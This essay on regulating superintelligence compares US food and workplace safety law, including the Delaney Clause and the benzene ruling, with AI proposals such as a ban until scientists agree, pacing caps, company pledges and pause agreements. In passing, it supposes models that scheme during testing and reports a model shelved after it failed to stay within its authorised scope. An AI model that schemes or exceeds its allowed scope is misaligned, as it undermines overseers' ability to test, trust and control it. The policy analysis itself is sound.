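Before anyone knows whether the risk will keep accumulating, governments will have to decide what AI companies may do. They could forbid superintelligence until it is certain to be safe, or allow it once developers have made it safer. American law has tried both approaches with cancer-causing chemicals, a much smaller danger.

### The Delaney Clause

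In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer. Under the Delaney Clause, named after the congressman behind it, regulators may not treat an additive as safe once suitable tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or large the benefit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recently allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Delaney wanted the door to such decisions "slammed shut and locked", according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on the clause in *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

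Scientists told Congress that nobody could yet determine a safe dose for carcinogens, so the only safe course was to ban them all. People who want to ban superintelligence because nobody can measure its risk reason similarly. But Congress demanded zero risk only for cancer. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* notes that for other harms, a congressional committee asked for reasonable certainty in its 1958 report and said that safety could not require "proof beyond any possible doubt".

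The ban affected few products at first. *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988) counts only four times that the FDA relied on the ban to keep a substance out of food. But the smallest amounts chemists could measure shrank by a factor of up to 10 million between 1930 and 1979. In 1955, chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. A survey in the early 1980s found 60 chemicals in food, 39 of them at levels that chemists in 1955 would probably have missed. The law could therefore apply to more foods even if the foods had not changed.

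Merrill, who had been the FDA's chief counsel, writes that such developments gave officials "irresistible incentives to reinterpret or ignore" the clause. In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics and for medicines applied to the skin, although both caused cancer in animals. It estimated a lifelong user's risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion from the orange dye and one in nine million from the red one. If all 240 million Americans had used both dyes for life, the red dye would have caused at most about 27 cancers, and the orange dye would have had at most about a 1% chance of causing one. A court overturned the approvals the next year, though it agreed that the risks could fairly be called trivial.

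The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also tried to exempt four pesticides found in foods such as raisins and tomato products, on the grounds that their risks were negligible. In *Les v. Reilly*, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had banned all such additives "regardless of the degree of risk involved", and that only Congress could change this.

The EPA had argued that enforcing the clause strictly made little sense. The law allowed cancer-causing pesticides on raw crops, and in processed food if processing did not concentrate them. Regulators might therefore have to ban one pesticide while a more dangerous one stayed legal. The clause also covered only cancer, so farmers could replace a banned pesticide with one that was more likely to cause some other illness.

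Supporters of the clause distrusted the people who would decide which risks were negligible. The Los Angeles Times' *Opening the Door for Carcinogens*, written when the EPA first announced its exception, objected that the exception gave a "highly politicized" agency broad discretion. A ban on all carcinogens leaves officials less room to give in to an industry, but someone still has to decide whether a test shows that a substance causes cancer. Merrill suspects that the FDA was more willing to reach that conclusion about new additives than about familiar ones.

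### Reasonable certainty of no harm

After the 1992 ruling, the EPA agreed to phase out some fungicides, and food companies that depended on them asked Congress for relief, according to the Cato Institute's *Good Bye Pesticide*. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. Lawmakers expected the EPA to keep allowing a lifetime cancer risk of up to one in a million, estimated on cautious assumptions.

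The new standard was looser for processed food but stricter for raw food, where the EPA had previously weighed health risks against the economic benefits of a pesticide. The EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* says the agency now also has to count exposure from other sources, including drinking water. Congress left an exception for some existing pesticides that protect people from a greater danger or prevent a serious disruption of the food supply. Even then, the lifetime risk can be at most twice the normal limit.

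For harms that have a safe dose, the lawmakers expected a hundredfold safety margin. Regulators find a dose that has no observable effect in animals, then set the limit for people a hundred times lower. Most people would accept that limit as safe, but it is a hundredfold reduction from a dose at which nobody has seen any harm, not from a danger as large as a 10% risk of extinction.

The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a food dye, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The FDA said the dye causes cancer in rats through a hormonal mechanism that doesn't occur in humans, and that the evidence does not support claims that it puts people at risk. The clause required the FDA to ban the dye anyway, and food companies have until January 2027 to replace it.

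### The benzene decision

The word "safe" in a law does not by itself mean zero risk. In the 1970s OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, lowered its limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene can cause leukaemia, but OSHA had only assumed that it did so at 10 parts per million. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the new limit, because "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and OSHA first had to find that existing workplaces were unsafe. The Court upheld the judgment of a lower court, which had said that OSHA could not demand completely risk-free workplaces regardless of cost.

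The two laws put the burden of proof on different sides. A company that wants to sell a new food additive has to show that the additive is safe, whereas OSHA had to show that benzene was dangerous at the levels workers already faced. If an AI regulator had to demonstrate a significant risk of extinction before acting, it might never be able to act, because there are no past extinctions by AI to learn from. If developers instead had to demonstrate that the risk was insignificant, they would face the same lack of evidence and would have to wait.

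### What carries over to extinction

The history of the Delaney Clause is a reason to avoid rules that ban a system as soon as a test reveals a fault. Suppose a law forbade the release of any model that ever schemed in testing, and a model schemed on average once in 10,000 trials. A company that ran 100 trials would have a 99% chance of seeing no scheming. A company that ran 100,000 would almost certainly find it and be barred from releasing the model. Such a law would give companies a reason to test less, unless it also specified how much they had to test.

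The usual criticism of the clause, that it bans trivial risks, doesn't apply to AI if the published estimates are even roughly right. A 10% risk of extinction is 100,000 times the EPA's limit for cancer risk. Even if it were cut a hundredfold, it would still be 1,000 times that limit, and it would threaten everyone at once.

Mistakes in a rule for AI are also harder to correct. Congress took 38 years to replace its rule for pesticides, but a rule that was too strict or too weak could harm only a limited number of people in that time. If a rule for superintelligence is too weak, there may be nobody left to amend it. This is a reason to choose a stricter rule for AI than for food.

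A strict rule for AI would be much harder to keep, though. Companies and countries fear losing a race to build advanced AI, so they have a strong motive to evade a ban. With food, a baker can do without Red No. 3, and no government fears falling behind its rivals if it bans contaminated raisins.

### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories would lift the prohibition only with firm public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

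The signatories don't ask for proof, and "safely" need not mean without any risk, as the benzene decision shows, so this is not a demand for a guarantee in either sense. A broad consensus also need not be unanimous, so Yampolskiy could not keep the ban in place by himself. But the consensus must be that development "will" be done safely, not merely that it can be, so scientists would have to trust the companies involved as well as the method.

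How much safety this would require depends on what risk scientists would accept and how many of them must agree. Suppose a quarter of them would call superintelligence safe at a 1% risk of extinction, half would require 0.01%, and the remaining quarter would require one in a million. The risk would have to fall to 0.01% if a broad consensus means three-quarters of scientists, or to one in a million if it means nine-tenths. Cutting the risk a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, would satisfy only the first quarter. The one-sentence statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or who would judge it.

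The condition also depends on what scientists believe about the risk, and they can be wrong. They might agree too early, as experts sometimes do, or still disagree long after someone has found a safe design. While opinions remain this divided, the condition amounts to a ban for the foreseeable future. Unlike the Delaney Clause, however, it includes a way to end the ban. Its requirement for public support also addresses the complaint that nobody has consented to the risk.

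### Letting developers define acceptable risk

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to define in advance which large-scale risks they consider acceptable, and to go ahead only if a model meets their criteria.

The code requires companies to commit to criteria for acceptable risk before they have a finished product to sell, and regulators can then hold them to those criteria. But it sets no common limit on the probability of a catastrophe. One company could accept a 1% chance and another a one-in-a-million chance, and both would have defined acceptable risk. The EPA, by contrast, applies its limit of one in a million to every manufacturer. A company's criteria also can't replace public consent, since the people who would bear the risk did not choose them.

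### Buying time to lower the risk

Pacing proposals aim to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known proposal in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that global cooperation follow. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slowing down could provide another year or two for alignment research, studying the inner workings of models, and testing.

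Amodei published the essay after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the industry's disregard for the dangers of AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead competing companies, quickly endorsed it, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. But the only step Anthropic committed to on its own was admitting the evaluators, which doesn't slow development.

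The AI Futures Project suggests four more specific rules:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all computing power going to customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%;
- a delay, for example of nine months, before a company may use a new model in its own AI research;
- a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

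A rule that demands only a reduction in risk can still allow a lot of danger. If three companies each used the full 1% cap every month for a year and a half, together they would create a 42% chance of catastrophe. Companies might well use the whole allowance, because in Gan's version of this rule a company slows down only enough to stay at the cap. People told only that the government had capped the risk at 1% might not realise that they had accepted a much higher total risk.

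### Promises under competition

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge from its safety policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A company is most likely to lack such a lead in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is strongest.

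Anthropic's reasoning resembles Greenblatt's argument that a relatively responsible company should not pause alone, which models of competition partly support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses Gan's scenario to study three competing companies. If one slows down, the others also slow down, but by less, so the total risk falls much less than it would under a rule that bound all three. But Anthropic had promised the public a pause that did not depend on what competitors did.

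An opinion article in The Business Times says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model would require caution, then moved them as competition increased.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No law required this, and it shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a release for safety. But the decision covered only one product. AISI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so development continued.

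OpenAI acted on a fault that its own staff had observed, whereas Anthropic's pledge concerned dangers that might arise later, and keeping it could have meant stopping for years. Two cases are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that companies find it easier to delay a model with a known defect than to wait for evidence that a model is safe.

Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires internal controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model of three companies, the accord does not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. But even if every company had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, five times the usual share in the model, the modeled chance of catastrophe would fall only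 from 75% to 54%.

### What delay costs

If the three companies in that model chose the common speed that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months instead of 18 to develop AI that outperforms top human experts, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The delay would benefit the companies even without counting the harm to everyone else, because a catastrophe would destroy their businesses too. They would still gain from slowing down together if the risk at full speed were 25%.

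Some kinds of delay would deprive customers of useful services. Gan's policy of doing a year of safety research first lowers the risk from 75% to 8%. A company's computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then repeat its full-speed development with an eighth of its computers instead of half. Because it uses the rest for safety work, customers get no service for two and a half years, and over five years they lose 13% of the value that AI services would have given them.

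Part of that loss comes from requiring a guarantee. The company has to wait a full year because the regulator can't rule out that safety research is about 30% less productive than the scenario assumes. If everyone knew the assumed figure was right, seven and a half months of preparation would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1%. Learning how well safety research works could therefore avoid about two-thirds of the loss.

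Gan doesn't convert lost services into lives, but the earlier example of AI's benefits allows a rough comparison. If a year's delay causes 600,000 deaths by postponing medical progress, it is worth accepting when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 13,000. The reduction in Gan's scenario is thousands of times larger than that. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is already below one in 13,000, or that safety research achieves almost nothing, would reach the opposite conclusion.

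A regulator also has to choose between predictable timing and predictable risk. If a rule fixes how companies divide their computing power, the timing of each advance is roughly predictable, but the danger depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A cap on risk fixes the danger but leaves the dates uncertain. Gan's scenario allows about a year of delay in total, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a foreign rival would need that long to catch up with a leader who stopped.

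### How long a pause can last

That rival limits what one country can achieve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. Even if the leader stops, the follower needs a year to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap on risk in the leading country can raise global risk. The cap makes the leader safer but slows it late in development, when the follower can catch up and have a very capable AI that is less safe than the leader's.

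A joint pause avoids this problem if each country can detect cheating in time to respond. In the model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could overtake the other side more quickly with each month. The countries need more and more monitoring to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. Matching, verified safety research extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. If monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the agreement never starts.

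These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses, so they are not forecasts. But they show why a ban that lasts until scientists agree is more demanding than a pause of fixed length. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year joint pause, which is much longer than any of the limits in Gan's examples, and a scientific consensus might take even longer. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove the main reason the model's agreements fail, but governments would have to control the supply of chips as well as their use.

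### When a ban is the safer choice

A ban that might fail is safer than a weaker rule only if it is likely enough to hold. Suppose there is no risk if the ban holds, companies race ahead at full risk if it fails, and everyone would obey the weaker rule. If the weaker rule divides the probability of catastrophe by k, the ban is safer only if its chance of holding is above 1 − 1/k. The baseline risk cancels out, so people who disagree about it can still use the formula. The table applies the formula to three reductions from a baseline of 75%.

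| Weaker rule | Risk it leaves | The ban is safer if its chance of holding is above |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases, as judged by the AI Futures Project | 40% | 47% |
| A year of safety research first, in Gan's scenario | 8% | 89% |
| Any rule that achieves a hundredfold reduction | 0.75% | 99% |

People who think partial measures achieve little should favour a ban even if it is quite likely to fail, while those who expect such measures to reduce the risk a hundredfold should favour a ban only if they are almost sure it would hold. Much of the argument about whether to demand certainty is a disagreement about how much partial measures would reduce the risk and how likely governments are to enforce a ban.

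Companies might break the weaker rule too. If there were only a 90% chance that they would do Gan's year of safety research, and they otherwise raced ahead, the ban would need only an 80% chance of holding to match the weaker rule. The chance that they would do the research may be below 90%, because companies have already abandoned pledges much less costly than a year without customers.

The formula counts only the risk of catastrophe, so it leaves out both the benefits that people lose under a ban and whether they consent to the risk. A rule that lowers the risk from 75% to 8% may save more lives in expectation than a ban that nobody enforces, but a government that adopts it has permitted an 8% chance of catastrophe, or 640 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Voters might reasonably refuse to authorise that even if they believed the calculation. A government could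 adopt the weaker rule as an emergency measure while it worked towards an enforceable ban, and say openly that it had failed to prevent the remaining risk and did not consider it acceptable.
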